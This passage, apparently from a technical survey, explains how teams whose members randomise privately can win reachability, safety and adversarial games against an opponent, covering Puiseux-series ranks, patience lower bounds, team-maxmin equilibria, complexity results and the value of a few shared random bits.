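Giving the two robots different crossing probabilities, p and q, does not shorten the wait. If the opponent always scans the first robot, the team loses with probability p and the game lasts 1/q rounds on average. If it always scans the second, p and q swap roles. To keep the chance of failure at or below λ, both p and q must be at most λ, so the game lasts at least 1/λ rounds on average. Changing p and q over time does not help either, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the same lower bound on the average wait against an opponent who always scans the robot more likely to cross.

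### One strategy for every error

A working family of strategies is easy to guess in the guarded-door game. For games in general, Brice and colleagues prove that deciding whether the team can win limit-surely is NP-complete. The harder half of the proof is showing that every "yes" answer has a short certificate, because such an answer involves infinitely many strategies, one for each permitted error λ.

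The proof first combines these strategies into one. Each probability becomes a Puiseux series, a sum of powers of ε such as 1 − ε or ε² + 3ε³, where ε stands for a positive quantity smaller than every positive real number. The exponents may be fractions if they have a common denominator. Such a strategy is winning if, against every response, the team's chance of failure contains only terms that vanish as ε goes to zero.

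Such a strategy exists whenever the team can win limit-surely. Brice and colleagues showed in *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* that the team needs no memory to exceed a threshold. Limit-sure winning therefore means that for every λ between 0 and 1, some memoryless team strategy wins with probability above 1 − λ against every response. This statement can be written using polynomial equations and inequalities, together with phrases like "for every" and "there is". By a classical theorem of algebra, any statement of this kind that is true of the real numbers is also true of algebraic Puiseux series. Among these series, λ can be ε itself, which gives a strategy whose probabilities are series.

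Conversely, a designer with a winning series strategy can meet any required error by replacing ε with a small enough real number. The same number works against all responses, because the opponent only has to consider finitely many deterministic memoryless ones. Replacing ε with a suitable power of a new symbol turns all fractional exponents into whole numbers.

Bewley and Kohlberg introduced series of this kind into the study of stochastic games in 1976. The new proof builds more directly on *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024), which considers a single player who sees only part of the state. The limit-sure problem for that player is undecidable in general and NP-complete when the player has a fixed amount of memory. The result for teams doesn't require a limit on memory, because team members see the whole state and need no memory.

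### Only the exponents matter

The rank of a probability is the smallest exponent in its series. At the guarded door, crossing has rank 1 and hiding has rank 0, since their probabilities are ε and 1 − ε. An action that a member never plays has infinite rank. In every state each member has at least one action of rank 0, because the probabilities must add up to 1.

Ranks follow simple rules:

- When probabilities multiply, their ranks add. The members draw independently, so the rank of a joint action is the sum of the members' ranks.
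- When probabilities add, the sum has the smaller of their ranks. The leading terms are positive and cannot cancel.
- When one probability is divided by another, their ranks subtract.

At the guarded door, success therefore has rank 0 + 1 = 1 and a collision has rank 1 + 1 = 2, so collisions become negligible compared with successes as ε goes to zero. The coefficients don't affect this. If the robots crossed with probabilities 5ε and 2ε, the team could still make its chance of failure arbitrarily small.

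Ranks also explain why the robots cannot do this at the sliding door. Suppose the first robot's left and right pushes have ranks a and c, and the second robot's have ranks b and d. When the left side is open, success has rank a + b, and the two ways of breaking the object have ranks a + d and c + b. Success has a lower rank than both only if b < d and a < c. When the right side is open, the robots need d < b and c < a. No choice of ranks satisfies both requirements.

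### Counting forests

In a game with many states, play may last many rounds before the team succeeds or fails, so comparing the ranks of a single round is not enough. Brice and colleagues use a classical formula for the probability that a random process ends in a particular final state.

Once both sides have fixed their strategies, the game becomes a graph with an arrow for every possible move between states. A spanning forest has exactly one outgoing arrow from each non-final state, and following its arrows always leads to a final state. Its weight is the product of the probabilities on its arrows. The chance of ending in a certain final state is the total weight of the forests that lead there from the start, divided by the total weight of all forests.

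The paper's example has two non-final states, 1 and 2, and two final states, 3 and 4. State 1 leads to state 2 or state 3 with probability 1/2 each. State 2 leads back to state 1 with probability 3/4 and to state 4 with probability 1/4. The arrows from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 1 form a loop, so a forest cannot contain both, which leaves three forests.

| Arrows | Weight | State 1 leads to |
|---|---|---|
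| 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 | 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 | 4 |
| 1 → 3 and 2 → 1 | 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 | 3 |
| 1 → 3 and 2 → 4 | 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 | 3 |

A process that starts in state 1 therefore ends in state 3 with probability

(3/8 + 1/8) / (1/8 + 3/8 + 1/8) = 4/5.

If x is the chance of ending in state 3 from state 1, then x = 1/2 + (1/2)(3/4)x, which also gives x = 4/5.

The formula contains only products, sums and a quotient, so the rules for ranks apply to it. The rank of a forest is the sum of the ranks of its arrows. The team's chance of failure goes to zero as ε does exactly when the lowest-ranked forest that leads from the start to failure has a higher rank than the lowest-ranked forest that leads from the start to the target.

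A game can have exponentially many forests, but an algorithm can find both minima in polynomial time. To find the lowest rank of a forest leading to failure, it deletes the target and redirects all arrows that pointed there back to the start. A forest that led from the start to the target now contains a loop, which rules it out. The remaining forests are trees whose arrows all lead to failure, and fast algorithms for finding the tree with the lowest rank have existed since the 1960s.

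A trap is a state from which the opponent can keep the play away from the target forever. Before drawing any forests, the proof turns every trap into a final state that also counts as a failure. For instance, the starting state would be a trap if only the first robot ever crossed at the guarded door.

### How rare do the rare actions have to be?

In the guarded-door game, rank 1 is enough. Other games need actions with much higher ranks, even when the team has a single member. *Winning concurrent reachability games requires doubly-exponential patience* (Hansen, Koucký and Miltersen, 2009) illustrates this with a riddle about Dante.

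Purgatory has seven terraces, and Dante starts on the first. Every day Lucifer hides a penny and Dante guesses whether it is heads or tails. A correct guess takes Dante up one terrace, or to Paradise if he is on the seventh. If he wrongly guesses heads, he goes back to the first terrace. If he wrongly guesses tails, he loses forever.

Dante can get to Paradise with probability as close to 1 as he likes, but only if he rarely guesses tails. Let heads have rank 0 on every terrace, and let rᵢ be the rank of tails on terrace i. Suppose Lucifer hides heads on the first i terraces and tails on all the higher ones. In each attempt to climb, Dante then risks losing on terrace i with rank rᵢ. To reach Paradise he has to guess tails on all the higher terraces, which has rank rᵢ₊₁ + … + r₇. He therefore needs

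rᵢ > rᵢ₊₁ + … + r₇.

On the seventh terrace, the rank only has to be positive. The smallest whole-number ranks that work are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, from the seventh terrace down to the first, so on the first terrace Dante guesses tails with probability about ε⁶⁴.

The patience of a strategy is 1 divided by the smallest positive probability it uses. Hansen and colleagues prove that Dante needs a patience of at least 12³² to guarantee a 3/4 chance of Paradise, even if he adapts to what Lucifer has done. This means he must use some positive probability of at most about 3 × 10⁻³⁵. Lucifer can then make him wait at least 2 × 10²⁵ years on average. If Dante instead tosses a fair coin every day, he has a 1/128 chance of reaching Paradise within a week.

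The long wait follows from the high patience. In a short game, an extremely rare action almost never happens. So if Dante could win often enough in short games, he could drop his rarest actions and do almost as well. That would give him a good strategy with lower patience, which the theorem rules out. Value iteration is just as slow here, since its n-th step computes the best chance of winning within n rounds. After 10²⁹ steps, it would still put Dante's chance below 0.74, although the true value is 1.

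With n terraces, the required patience is doubly exponential in n. Hansen and colleagues also show that two-player reachability games never need more than doubly exponential patience. According to *Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games with Safety and Reachability Objectives* (2015), the player trying to keep the game from reaching the target may also need doubly exponential patience. Even with a single non-final state, a player may need patience that is exponential in the number of actions. Like the square-root-sum result, these lower bounds also apply to teams.

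Writing out such a small probability takes exponentially many digits, so a strategy with explicit probabilities may be too long for a certificate. The strategy's ranks are much shorter to write. With n terraces, Dante's highest rank is 2ⁿ⁻¹, which has only n binary digits.

Brice and colleagues prove that short enough ranks exist whenever the team can win limit-surely. Let N be the number of combinations of a member, a state and an action. The team then has a winning strategy whose finite ranks are whole numbers no greater than N^(N/2). With 100 combinations, the bound is 10¹⁰⁰, which has 333 binary digits.

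The proof keeps the supports of one winning strategy and treats its finite ranks as unknowns. For each response, the forests that lead to failure must have a higher rank than some fixed forest that leads to the target. Each forest's rank is the smallest of several sums of action ranks, so these conditions become linear inequalities whose coefficients are all −1, 0 or 1.

The solutions form a region with flat sides and at least one corner. At a corner, enough inequalities hold with equality to determine all the ranks. Cramer's rule expresses each rank as a ratio of two determinants, and Hadamard's inequality limits their size to N^(N/2). Multiplying all the ranks by their common denominator makes them whole numbers and preserves the inequalities. There may be exponentially many inequalities, but they don't have to be listed, because the proof only requires that a solution exist.

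### One response instead of a billion

Given the ranks, a verifier can check the team's strategy against one response by comparing forests. But an opponent with two actions in each of 30 states has more than a billion deterministic memoryless responses. Brice and colleagues avoid checking them all by adding a single response to the certificate and testing whether it is the opponent's best.

In each state, the verifier checks whether the opponent could raise the team's chance of failure by taking a different action once and then returning to the given response. If the opponent can't do so in any state, the response is optimal. This works because traps now count as final states, so every response leads to a final state with probability 1. With 30 states and two actions in each, the verifier needs at most 30 tests instead of about a billion.

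Each test compares two series, and the lowest terms may cancel. In one of the paper's examples, the opponent starts by choosing between two actions. One leads straight to success or failure and the other passes through an intermediate state first, but either way the team fails with a probability of rank 1. To find the better action, the verifier would have to look at later terms, which can be sums over exponentially many forests.

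Brice and colleagues break such ties by changing the ranks. They number the m arrows from 0 to m − 1, multiply every arrow's rank by 2ᵐ⁺¹, and then add 2ⁱ to the rank of arrow i. Every whole number has only one binary expansion, so different sets of arrows now have different total ranks. The added powers of two sum to less than 2ᵐ, so they cannot reverse a strict comparison between the original ranks.

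The example has five arrows. With the new ranks, the team's chance of failure is about ε⁵⁶ if the opponent takes the direct route and about ε⁶² if it takes the other. Because ε is small, ε⁵⁶ is larger, so the direct route is better for the opponent.

In the altered game, the sign of each comparison depends on a single lowest term. That term corresponds to a spanning tree, and the verifier can find it in polynomial time with a standard method called weighted matroid intersection.

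A response is dangerous if the team's chance of failure against it in the original game does not vanish as ε goes to zero. The opponent's best response in the altered game is enough to determine whether a dangerous response exists, even though the two games have different probabilities. In the altered game, the chance of failure has rank at most 2ᵐ − 1 against a dangerous response, and against any other response it is zero or has rank at least 2ᵐ + 1. Lower ranks mean higher probabilities, so every dangerous response is better for the opponent than every other response. Therefore, if the best response is not dangerous, no dangerous response exists.

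The complete certificate therefore consists of one rank for each combination of a member, a state and an action, and one opponent action for each state that is not final. A designer can also build the team's strategy from the ranks by having each member play each action with probability proportional to ε raised to the action's rank. The certificate does not specify how small ε must be for a given error.

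### Why finding the ranks is hard

NP-hardness comes from the clique games, where the team can win limit-surely only if it can win almost surely.

The problem is easy with shared randomness. The algorithm of de Alfaro and colleagues for two players takes quadratic time and finds exponents step by step. In the snowball game, hiding never makes the runner lose, so it gets exponent 0. If the thrower throws while the runner hides, the runner gets home. The runner can therefore take an action that is dangerous only against a throw, as long as it is much rarer than hiding. Running is such an action, so it gets exponent 1.

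A team with shared randomness can give every joint action its own exponent in this way. At the guarded door, it gives "only the first crosses" and "only the second crosses" exponent 0 and never plays "both cross". With private coins, the rank of "both cross" is the sum of the two robots' ranks for crossing, so it is finite whenever both robots sometimes cross. Changing the rank of one member's action changes the rank of every joint action that contains it, so a choice that helps against one opponent action may hurt against another.

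Even so, the limit-sure problem, which asks whether the team can exceed every probability below 1, may be easier to decide than whether the team can exceed a particular threshold, such as 99%. The limit-sure problem is in NP because only ranks matter, whereas the best known upper bound for a particular threshold is ∃R.

### Why safety is different

If a team that must stay safe forever can win with probability arbitrarily close to 1 (limit-surely), it can also win with probability 1 (almost surely), so the linear-time algorithm for sure safety decides both. De Alfaro and colleagues stated this for two players and for coalitions with shared randomness, and Brice and colleagues extend it to teams with private coins.

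The proof starts with a sequence of team strategies that guarantee safety with probability at least 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Each strategy is a list of probabilities, one for every member, history and action. Because these probabilities all lie between 0 and 1, compactness implies that a subsequence of the strategies converges to a single limit strategy at every history.

The limit strategy keeps the guarantees because the chance of staying safe for the first n rounds depends on only finitely many of the listed probabilities and changes continuously with them. Against any opponent, the limit strategy therefore stays safe for the first n rounds with probability at least 1/2, at least 2/3, and so on, so this probability is 1. Since this holds for every n, the team stays safe forever with probability 1.

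The same argument fails when the goal is to reach a target. At the guarded door, as ε goes to zero, the strategies that win with probability 1 − ε approach the strategy in which both robots always hide, which never wins. These strategies take longer and longer to reach the target, so no fixed number of rounds is enough for all of them to reach it with high probability.

A more direct argument shows how large the remaining risk is when a team cannot stay safe with certainty. The algorithm for sure safety then deletes the starting state after at most k passes, where k is the number of safe states. From any deleted state, whatever the members play, some opponent action may lead to an unsafe state or to one that the algorithm deleted earlier. If the opponent chooses uniformly among d actions, and η is the smallest positive transition probability, this happens with probability at least η/d. The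 team therefore becomes unsafe within k rounds with probability at least

(η/d)ᵏ.

With five safe states, two opponent actions and no chance moves, this is 1/32. Then either the team can stay safe with certainty, or it can guarantee safety with probability at most 31/32.

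## Is an equilibrium easier to find, and is it good enough?

Finding the best guarantee for a team with private coins is NP-hard even in a one-round game, so many algorithms search for a Nash equilibrium instead. A Nash equilibrium gives every player, including the opponent, a strategy such that no player can do better by changing only their own. In an ε-approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by such a change. By Nash's theorem, every finite one-round game has at least one equilibrium.

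### The best guarantee belongs to an equilibrium

A team-maxmin equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which the team's strategy attains the max-min value, the best payoff the team can guarantee. Von Stengel and Koller (1997) introduced the idea in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* and proved that in every finite one-round game against a single opponent, any team strategy that attains this value is part of such an equilibrium.

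In team matching pennies, Ada and Bertrand each toss a fair coin, which guarantees them a 1/4 chance of winning, and the opponent tosses a fair coin too. The team then wins a quarter of the time whatever Ada does, so she has no reason to change, and neither does Bertrand. If the opponent instead chose tails 60% of the time, Ada could always choose tails and raise the team's chance to 30%. The opponent can hold a committed team to 1/4 without randomising, but in an equilibrium it must randomise so that neither member gains by switching.

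At the equilibrium, two members may still be able to do better by changing their strategies together. If Ada and Bertrand both switched to "always heads", they would win half the time against the opponent's fair coin.

To prove the theorem, one has to find an opponent strategy that discourages every member at once. Iimura (2024), in *On the team-maxmin equilibria*, gives a version of the proof that also covers games with infinitely many actions. Let x = (x₁, …, xₖ) be a team strategy with the best guarantee, V, and let u be the team's payoff. Each member i proposes a new strategy x′ᵢ. Against an opponent strategy y, add up what each proposal would achieve if the other members kept to x:

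S(x′, y) = u(x′₁, x₂, …, xₖ, y) + … + u(x₁, …, xₖ₋₁, x′ₖ, y).

This sum never multiplies two proposals together, so the minimax theorem applies to it, although it fails for the game itself.

If nobody changes anything, the sum is guaranteed to be at least kV. Suppose some set of proposals guaranteed more, say kV + δ. Every member could then follow their proposal with a small probability ε and otherwise keep to x. The team's payoff against y would be

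(1 − kε) u(x, y) + ε S(x′, y),

apart from terms of order ε², which come from several members following their proposals at once. This is at least V + εδ, so for small ε the team would have a better guarantee than V, which is impossible.

The most that proposals can guarantee is therefore kV, and by the minimax theorem the opponent has a strategy y that keeps the sum at or below kV. If nobody changes, the sum is k times u(x, y), so u(x, y) is at most V. Since x guarantees at least V, u(x, y) equals V and y is a best response. If only one member changes, the other k − 1 terms add up to (k − 1)V, so the term for the member who changed is at most V. No member gains by changing alone, so x and y form an equilibrium.

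No equilibrium gives the team more than V. In any equilibrium, the opponent is playing a best response, so the team receives exactly what its strategy guarantees, and no strategy guarantees more than V. All team-maxmin equilibria therefore have the same value, and they are the best equilibria for the team.

### Bad equilibria

Other equilibria can be much worse. Suppose Ada and Bertrand both always say heads and the opponent always says tails. If either teammate alone switches to tails, that player matches the opponent but no longer matches the other teammate. Neither can gain, so this is an equilibrium in which the team never wins. The game has exactly three equilibria: this one, the same one with heads and tails exchanged, and the one with fair coins, which is worth 1/4.

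Basilico and colleagues divide the team's payoff in the team-maxmin equilibrium by its payoff in the worst Nash equilibrium. They prove that this ratio can be infinite even with two members, two actions per player and payoffs of 0 or 1. In team matching pennies, for example, these payoffs are 1/4 and 0. By contrast, the loss from lacking shared randomness is finite for any given number of members and actions.

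The guarded door has an equilibrium that is even worse in absolute terms, because the robots never get through, although they could win with probability as close to 1 as they like. In this equilibrium, the first robot always crosses, the second always hides, and the opponent always scans the first. If the second robot also crossed, the two would collide, and if the first hid, neither would cross.

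Some bad equilibria are stable, unlike those in these examples, where a member who switches alone loses nothing. Suppose Ada and Bertrand each choose plan A or plan B, and the opponent has no influence. The team receives 0.1 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 if they differ. "Both A" is an equilibrium, and if either member switched alone, the team's payoff would fall from 0.1 to 0.

Team members who compute their strategies separately also have to agree on which equilibrium to play. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player can take their part from a different equilibrium and the result is still an equilibrium. *Correlation-Based Algorithm for Team-Maxmin Equilibrium in Multiplayer Extensive-Form Games* points out that this fails with more players. If Ada takes her part from "both A" and Bertrand takes his from "both B", they receive nothing.

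### Two kinds of precision

Since an equilibrium always exists, the question is how hard it is to find one, and NP-completeness is a poor measure of that. Theorists classify such search problems by the reason why a solution must exist:

- In PLS (polynomial local search), every candidate has a score, and an algorithm can quickly find a better neighbour unless the candidate is a local optimum. With finitely many candidates, the improvements have to stop somewhere.
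- In PPAD, a solution exists because a path through a huge graph must have a second end. Finding an approximate Nash equilibrium in a general game is PPAD-complete, even with two players.
- CLS (continuous local search) includes problems such as following the slope of a function until it is nearly flat. Fearnley and colleagues proved in 2021 that CLS contains exactly the problems that are in both PLS and PPAD.

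*Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2023) proves that finding an approximate equilibrium for a team against one opponent is CLS-complete. It also gives an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the game and in 1/ε, if payoffs are not too large. The two results are compatible because the hardness result measures precision by the number of digits needed to write ε, which is only 100 for an ε of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The bound on the algorithm's steps is proportional to 1/ε⁴ and grows 10,000-fold with every extra decimal digit, so the algorithm is suitable for an error of 1% but not for one of 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

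The hardness proof needed teams with many members. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2025) showed that two members are enough. Without an opponent, two members can find an equilibrium by looking up the joint action with the highest payoff. However, finding an equilibrium in which both use the same strategy in a symmetric game is CLS-complete. The proof adds an opponent who can punish any difference between the two members' strategies, much like the opponent in the games that Brice and colleagues built from equations.

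The 2025 paper also describes a game between two team members and one opponent in which the only equilibrium has irrational probabilities, so an algorithm that writes probabilities as fractions can only approximate it. In larger teams, finding an equilibrium can be hard even without an opponent. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (2026) proves that the problem is CLS-hard when players in a network only have to coordinate with their neighbours.

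### Climbing towards an equilibrium

The 2023 algorithm repeats three steps. It first finds the opponent's best response to the team's current strategy. Each team member then adjusts their own probabilities slightly in the direction that helps most against that response. Finally, the algorithm uses a linear program to search for an opponent strategy that would form an equilibrium with the team's new strategy, and it stops if it finds one that is accurate enough.

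Moving all the members at once matters because improving one at a time can get stuck away from an equilibrium. In team matching pennies, this happens when Ada says heads 90% of the time and Bertrand 10%. This is not an equilibrium, because the opponent would have to say heads 90% of the time to keep Ada from changing, but 10% of the time to keep Bertrand from changing. In the new algorithm, the opponent's best response alternates between heads and tails. A step against heads raises Ada's probability of heads a little and Bertrand's a lot, and a step against tails lowers Ada's a lot and Bertrand's a little. Together, the steps bring both closer to fair coins.

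The team's guarantee can fall in a single step, so progress in the proof is measured with a smoothed version of it, called the Moreau envelope. The envelope at the current strategy is the highest value, over all team strategies, of the guarantee minus a penalty for distance from the current strategy. It rises by at least a fixed multiple of ε⁴ in every step until the team's strategy is nearly stationary, meaning that no small change would raise the guarantee much. Von Stengel and Koller's argument about the team's best strategy also holds, with small errors, for any nearly stationary strategy, so the linear program succeeds.

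The algorithm works with each member's own probabilities and never lists the joint actions, so it can handle large teams if there is a fast way to compute expected payoffs.

However, the algorithm has no way to avoid bad equilibria. In the game with plans A and B, if both members start by choosing A more than 10/11 of the time, every step makes A more likely and the search ends at 0.1 instead of 1. In team matching pennies, suppose Ada and Bertrand both say heads 99% of the time and the opponent says tails. They win 0.01% of rounds, and neither could raise this above 1% by changing strategy alone. This is a 0.01-approximate equilibrium, so a search that started there could stop immediately.

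The team's strategy in an ε-approximate equilibrium still guarantees at least the team's payoff at that equilibrium minus ε, and a designer can compute the exact guarantee by trying each of the opponent's actions. This does not show that no other strategy would do better. In a one-round game with a manageable number of joint actions, the linear program for shared randomness gives an upper limit on what the team can guarantee. If the equilibrium's guarantee is close to that limit, the equilibrium is good enough. Otherwise, the designer cannot tell whether the search stopped too early or the team needs shared randomness to do better.

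The linear program also provides a fallback. The conversion that Basilico and colleagues use to bound the loss from private coins turns the best shared plan into a private one that keeps a known fraction of its value. An equilibrium search alone guarantees no such fraction, so it makes sense to compute the converted plan first and keep it unless the search finds a better one.

How much stability matters depends on how the team operates. Agents that keep adjusting their own strategies will abandon any plan that one of them can improve, so they can settle only on an equilibrium. A team doesn't need this kind of stability if engineers fix every member's controller before deployment, and the guarantee then matters more.

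### Discounted games with many rounds

*Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to stochastic games with discounted payoffs. Each round's payoff depends on the state and everyone's actions, and a payoff after t rounds is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1.

Each member has a memoryless strategy with separate probabilities for every state. In each iteration, solving a Markov decision process gives the opponent's best response, and each member then adjusts its strategy slightly against that response. At least one of the team strategies visited is close to a stationary point, and a few picked at random are very likely to include one. A linear program then computes the opponent's part of the equilibrium.

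That last part is harder to justify than in a single round. The team's probabilities now affect which states come next, so the constraints contain products of these probabilities and the unknown values of those states, and ordinary linear-programming duality no longer applies. Kalogiannis and colleagues prove that suitable Lagrange multipliers still exist. There is one for each state and opponent action, and it measures how strongly the corresponding constraint limits the best solution. Together, the multipliers show how often the opponent should take each action in each state.

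In a discounted problem with a single agent, a strategy that no small change can improve is usually the best one overall. Kalogiannis and colleagues note that the property behind this does not hold for teams, so bad equilibria are possible.

The running time is polynomial in the number of states, the total number of actions, 1/ε and 1/(1 − γ), but the exponents are high. For a game with three states, two actions for each of three players, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the formula in the paper gives more than 10²⁵ steps. Actual runs may need far fewer, but the guarantee is mainly of theoretical interest.

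Discounting also changes the problem when the team only wants to reach a target. At the guarded door, if the robots receive 1 for getting through and γ is 0.99, the best plan is for each robot to cross with probability 1/11 in every round, which gets them through with probability 10/11, or about 91%. Without discounting, they could always do better by crossing less often, so no plan is best and the game has no team-maxmin equilibrium. A 99.9% chance of success is optimal only if γ is about 0.999999. The prescribed number of steps grows with the twelfth power of 1/(1 − γ), so raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999999 multiplies it by 10⁴⁸.

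### Several opponents

These algorithms rely on having a single opponent. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, prove that finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete with two players on each side and only private coins. The problem is this hard even if the allowed error ε shrinks only polynomially as the game grows. An algorithm with running time polynomial in the game's size and 1/ε would therefore put all of PPAD in P. Whether a fixed error such as 1% is also hard to achieve remains open.

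Separate opponents can do as much damage to a committed team as a single merged opponent can, because a deterministic plan is enough. But in an equilibrium, they must also leave no team member with a reason to switch strategies. This can require a correlated mixture of plans, which opponents who randomize independently cannot produce.

*Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games* (Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals, 2026) identifies a case that remains easy. Each opponent has a separate payoff that depends only on the team's actions and that opponent's own action, and the team wants to keep the total of these payoffs low. Rangers who face several independent poachers are in roughly this position.

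In their example, two guards protect two locations against two intruders. An intruder gets the full value of a location if it is unguarded, half if one guard is there and nothing if both are. The first intruder values the locations at 0.8 and 0.2, and the second at 0.4 and 0.6. In equilibrium, each guard chooses the first location 80% of the time, as does the first intruder. The second intruder always chooses the second location. The expected payoff is 0.16 for the first intruder and 0.48 for the second.

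Correlation does not help opponents of this kind, because their total payoff depends only on how often each of them takes each action. Maddila and colleagues therefore start their proof from an equilibrium against one merged opponent. They then have each separate opponent play its actions with the same frequencies as in that equilibrium, which gives an equilibrium of the original game. Ten opponents with two actions each would give the merged opponent 1,024 actions, but the algorithm does not have to list them because it computes each opponent's best response separately. Its running time is again polynomial in the size of the original game and in 1/ε.

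The guard example does not show how well this works when coordination matters. A second guard at a location helps exactly as much as the first, so the guards would gain nothing from a shared coin.

### Members who want different things

So far, all members have received the same payoff. *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which they do not. Two members each choose to dare or to give way. If both give way, each receives 6. If only one dares, that member receives 7 and the other receives 2. If both dare, both receive 0. The opponent has one action that is always better than the other, so the members effectively play among themselves.

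A designer who gives both members the average payoff will conclude that both should give way, for a total of 12. But each member would rather dare if the other gives way, since it would then get 7 instead of 6. If one member dares, the total falls to 9, and if both do, it falls to 0.

With private coins, the best equilibrium has each member dare a third of the time, for an average total of about 9.3. Zhang proposes the co-opetition equilibrium instead, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each member. Half the time, the mediator tells both to give way. Otherwise, it tells one of them, chosen at random, to dare and the other to give way. A member who hears "give way" expects 14/3 from either action, and one who hears "dare" does best to obey. The average total is 10.5. This relies on shared randomness, which the mediator supplies.

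Zhang measures the loss from ignoring the differences as the team's payoff in the best co-opetition equilibrium minus the payoff it ends up with, and proves that this loss has no upper limit. The proof uses games with larger and larger payoffs, so the result is partly a matter of scale. The proof also assumes that both members abandon the plan at the same moment. If only one had done so in the example, the loss would have been 1.5 instead of 10.5.

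Finding a co-opetition equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and finding the best one for the team is NP-hard, even with a mediator and shared random bits. But if all members have the same payoff, or payoffs that meet a somewhat weaker consistency condition, a linear program finds the best one in polynomial time.

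## How much is recovered if the team shares a little randomness?

Many teams fall between having only private coins and sharing an unlimited random source. Engineers might load a short list of secret random bits into every component, or give a common source to only some members. In some games, a short list recovers almost all of the loss. Giving every pair of members a separate source helps much less in a large team.

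### One draw from a short list

In a one-round game against an opponent with k actions, the team needs to share only one random draw from a list of at most k joint actions. This follows from the linear program for the best shared plan.

Suppose a plan gives positive probability to more than k joint actions. Let z(a) be a change in the probability of joint action a, and look for changes that satisfy

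Σₐ z(a) = 0 and Σₐ z(a) u(a, b) = δ for every opponent action b,

where u is the team's payoff. These are k + 1 linear equations in at least k + 2 unknowns, so they have a solution in which some z(a) is not zero. If δ is negative, reverse all the signs. The changes now raise the payoff against every opponent action by the same amount, or leave it as it was. Since the changes add up to zero, some of them are negative, and the team can scale them up until one joint action has probability zero. Repeating this leaves at most k joint actions and never lowers the guarantee.

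With n fair bits, the team can produce only probabilities that are multiples of 1/2ⁿ, so the probabilities on the list may need rounding. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, rounding lowers the team's guarantee by at most k/2ⁿ⁺². In the earlier game with three tests, the best shared plan chooses evenly among three joint actions and guarantees 2/3. With ten bits, the members can choose them with probabilities 341/1024, 341/1024 and 342/1024, which guarantees 0.666, compared with 0.618 from private coins alone.

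### Ten bits for two robots

A game with many rounds can use up more bits, but the robots at the sliding door still need very few. Suppose they hold a list of n secret shared bits and use one per round, both pushing left for 0 and right for 1. They never break the object in these rounds, and each round gets it through the door with probability 1/2. With probability 1/2ⁿ, they use up the list without succeeding. They then toss private coins, which still win with probability 1/3. Their guarantee is therefore

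1 − (2/3) × 2⁻ⁿ.

This is 2/3 with one shared bit, 11/12 with three and about 0.9993 with ten. These figures are calculated from the values Brice and colleagues give for no shared bits and for an unlimited supply.

No other use of n bits does better. The opponent can guess which of the 2ⁿ possible lists the robots hold and respond as if the guess were right, which it is with probability 2⁻ⁿ. When it is right, the robots are a team with only private coins, and the opponent can keep their chance of winning to at most 1/3. The robots therefore fail with probability at least (2/3) × 2⁻ⁿ.

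The same argument applies to any game. If the team can guarantee at most v with private coins, it can guarantee at most 1 − (1 − v)/2ⁿ with n shared bits.

Brice and colleagues show that an unlimited shared random source lets the robots at the guarded door succeed with certainty rather than near-certainty. No finite list of shared random bits is enough, because for any particular list, the robots' plan has some chance of failing against some response, and the opponent might guess the list and choose that response.

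But a few shared bits make the game much shorter. To win with probability 99.9999% using private coins, the robots need a million rounds on average. With ten shared bits, they can let each bit decide who crosses, and if the bits run out, each robot can cross with probability 0.001 in every later round. They use all ten bits without winning with probability 1/1,024 and then collide with probability 0.001, so they fail less than once in a million games. The average game lasts about three rounds.

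### Why a bit works only once

When the robots push against the closed side, the opponent sees that the object has not moved. Since it knows which side was closed, it can work out which way they pushed and so which bit they used. If they use the same bit again, the opponent keeps the door where it is and they never get through. Robots that reuse a single bit forever win with probability 1/2, compared with 2/3 if they switch to private coins after the first round.

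A cleverer way of stretching the list does not help against an opponent with unlimited computing power. *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich and Fortnow, 2011) considers a single player who has fewer random bits than there are rounds. The opponent lists every possible seed and the calls it would produce. In each round, it predicts the call that most of the remaining seeds produce, then crosses out the seeds that don't match the player's actual call. Whenever the opponent guesses wrong, it eliminates at least half of the remaining seeds. Over 100 rounds, a player with 50 random bits loses at least 75 rounds on average. The player could do equally well by using one bit per round for 50 rounds and then losing the remaining 50.

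Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, extend this to all repeated two-player zero-sum games in which the players have to randomise. The number of random bits must grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A team whose only random source is shared is in the same position as this single player, but members who also have private coins can at least use those.

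Against an opponent with limited computing power, a team can use a pseudorandom generator to stretch a short secret seed into a long sequence that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell from random bits. Such generators exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Much of cryptography relies on one-way functions, but nobody has proved that they exist. Hubáček and colleagues show that if they do not exist, even an efficient opponent can exploit a player who has too few random bits.

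### How to ration secret bits

Suppose Ada and Bertrand play team matching pennies repeatedly and want to win as often as possible. They have one secret shared bit for every two rounds, and the opponent sees all their past calls. If they follow a shared bit in every other round and toss private coins in the rest, they win 3/8 of the time.

*Communication Requirements for Generating Correlated Random Variables* (Cuff, 2008) gives a formula for the lowest rate at which one team member can secretly send bits to the other and still achieve a given average payoff. The formula uses Wyner's common information, which measures how much a common signal must reveal about two actions for them to be independent once the signal is known.

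The formula shows that coordinating a little in every round can take more shared bits than necessary. Ada and Bertrand could also win 3/8 of the time by agreeing with probability 3/4 in each round, with heads and tails equally likely, but this would take about 0.61 shared bits per round instead of 0.5.

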